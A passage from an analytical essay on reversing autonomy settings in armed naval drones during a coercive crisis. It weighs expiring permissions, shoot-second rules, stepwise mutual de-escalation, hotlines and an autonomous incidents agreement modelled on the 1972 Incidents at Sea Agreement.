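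The coercing state also has reason to fear lowering the setting. Its drones react more slowly once they need human approval again, and a target that has only pretended to yield could attack them. Its leaders may also worry about how it would look to lower the setting before the target has publicly complied. CNAS finds a similar difficulty in proposals to keep autonomous systems out of disputed areas. Governments may think that staying out of an area would weaken their claim to it, and incidents are most likely to escalate in these areas.

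### Whether easy reversal makes a threat weaker

The changes that are easiest to undo might also be the hardest to see and the least committing. If so, a state would have to choose between a threat that it can call off and a threat that works. The changes discussed so far allow a rough test:

| Change | Time needed to undo it | Can the target see it? | Does it commit the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
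| Human veto replaces approval | Seconds, for drones in contact | Barely | Very little |
| Crewed boats become permitted targets | Seconds, for drones in contact | Usually only after an incident or a leak | Very little |
| Drones that lose their link keep hunting | Seconds beforehand; impossible until the link returns | Usually only by jamming a drone | Strongly, once the link has failed |
| The patrol moves into the strait | Hours or days | Yes | Somewhat |
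| The government declares an exclusion zone | One announcement | Yes | Yes, because its reputation is at stake |
| The navy sends out drones with no receiver for orders | Days, until they return or run out of fuel | Yes, if inspectors know the hull type | Strongly |

The conjecture fits the first two changes and the last one well, and moving the patrol fairly well. It does not fit the exclusion zone or the 1973 alert. A government can cancel an exclusion zone as quickly as it declared one, yet the zone is visible and damaging to abandon. The 1973 alert was also visible around the world, yet much of it ended within days. The conjecture seems to hold mainly for changes inside software, where neither the change nor its reversal leaves much trace.

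A rule that drones keep hunting after losing their link is a more dangerous exception. Nobody can undo it once the link has failed. The target usually can't see the rule, so the coercing state would run a risk that puts no pressure on anyone, as the Soviet Union did with the hidden torpedoes on its submarines near Cuba.

A state could try to make its signal both visible and quick to reverse by pairing a software change with a physical one, for example by moving the patrol into the strait on the day it switches to human veto. The target would see the patrol move but would still have to take the government's word for the software change. It would probably judge the reversal by whether the drones left the strait, and withdrawing them takes much longer than changing a rule.

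### Permissions that expire

The remaining risk would be much smaller if drones returned to a tighter setting without needing an order. A navy could permit the looser setting for 24 hours at a time. When the permission ran out, each drone would go back to requiring human approval unless it had received a fresh order with a valid code. In the recall example, the eight missing drones would then add a risk of at most 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The usable range would run from about 5.2 to 7.6 per cent, nearly as wide as with a perfect recall.

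Expiry would also help with organisational reversal, because officers who wanted to keep the looser setting would have to ask for it again. Leaders could also back down quietly by letting the permission lapse. But renewal could become routine, as it often does with emergency powers.

The main disadvantage of expiry is that it gives the target an alternative to yielding. If the target can jam the drones for a day, their permission runs out and the danger falls without any concession. Daily renewal also brings back the series of deliberate choices that Schelling's box avoided. A target that sees the coercing state's leaders deciding every day whether to renew the permission may expect them to lose their nerve.

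A longer permission would reduce both problems but leave more risk after a recall. In the strait example, a permission of six days or more could leave no usable range. Three days might be a reasonable compromise if the target cannot jam the whole patrol for that long.

Almost all of the remaining risk would disappear if drones stopped looking for targets, held their fire and sailed home as soon as they lost contact. But an adversary could then stop them from attacking by jamming their communications. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important because American forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Drones programmed to withdraw when they lose contact may therefore be nearly useless if the crisis leads to war.

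A less drastic rule would let a drone without a link fire only at something that had fired on it first. CNAS calls this a "shoot-second posture" and suggests that it could be stable if every country adopted it. The rule would suit drones that the coercing state is trying to recall, because a target state that has yielded should have no reason to shoot at them. But the drone would still have to recognise correctly that it was under fire.

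### Lowering the settings together

If both sides have raised their settings, neither may want to lower theirs first. They could take turns making small reductions, each waiting for the other to follow before going further. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something similar for the Cold War in 1962, starting with small unilateral steps that would not endanger the side taking them.

The risk of war continues while the two sides take turns lowering their settings. In the earlier formula for two interacting forces, this risk is 4.8 per cent a day when both are at level 4. As they take turns going down one level, the daily risk falls to 3.8, 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 1.0 and finally 0.6 per cent, when both are at level 1. At one step a day, the chance of war between the first step and the last is about 11 per cent, which is more than either side in the strait example should accept. At one step an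 hour, it is about 0.5 per cent. The formula is only illustrative, but two sides whose forces make each other more dangerous should lower their settings quickly.

Quick steps are hard to check because neither side can see the other's software change. Governments could therefore begin with something visible, such as pulling both patrols five kilometres back from the middle of the strait. That would immediately reduce encounters, even if one side was lying about its software.

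Hotlines can help coordinate these steps. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. A coercing state that could not reach eight of its drones might use such a line to send their last known positions and ask the target's captains to stay away. If this halved the number of encounters, the remaining risk would fall from 2 to about 1 per cent. The message would embarrass the coercing state and help the target find and destroy the drones, but losing eight uncrewed boats may be better than letting them start a war.

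A hotline is more useful if officers on both sides already know what to expect from each other's machines. CNAS and Horowitz have proposed an autonomous incidents agreement for this purpose. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set up regular meetings between the two navies to discuss incidents. The 1972 agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could have. It was already in force in October 1973, when the two fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean without firing, although nobody can show how much of that restraint came from the agreement.

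CNAS suggests that an agreement on autonomous systems could also provide for talks between the two militaries when questions arise. It would not have to be legally binding, and the best rules would be those a country gains nothing by breaking. CNAS compares it to maritime prize law, an older set of rules for how warships and privateers treated merchant ships. The rules applied when warships and privateers were too far from their superiors to receive orders, much like a drone that has lost its communications link.

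In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI. He too used the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz thinks an agreement could build on the two countries' existing talks about incidents at sea.

An incidents agreement would be most useful to a state that had raised its setting as a precaution and wanted to lower it safely, and much less useful to one that had raised it as a threat. If the agreement included a shoot-second rule, a coercing state would break it by letting its drones fire on boats that came too close. If it did so to pressure the target, the target could stop trusting the channel just when the coercing state needed it to explain a recall.
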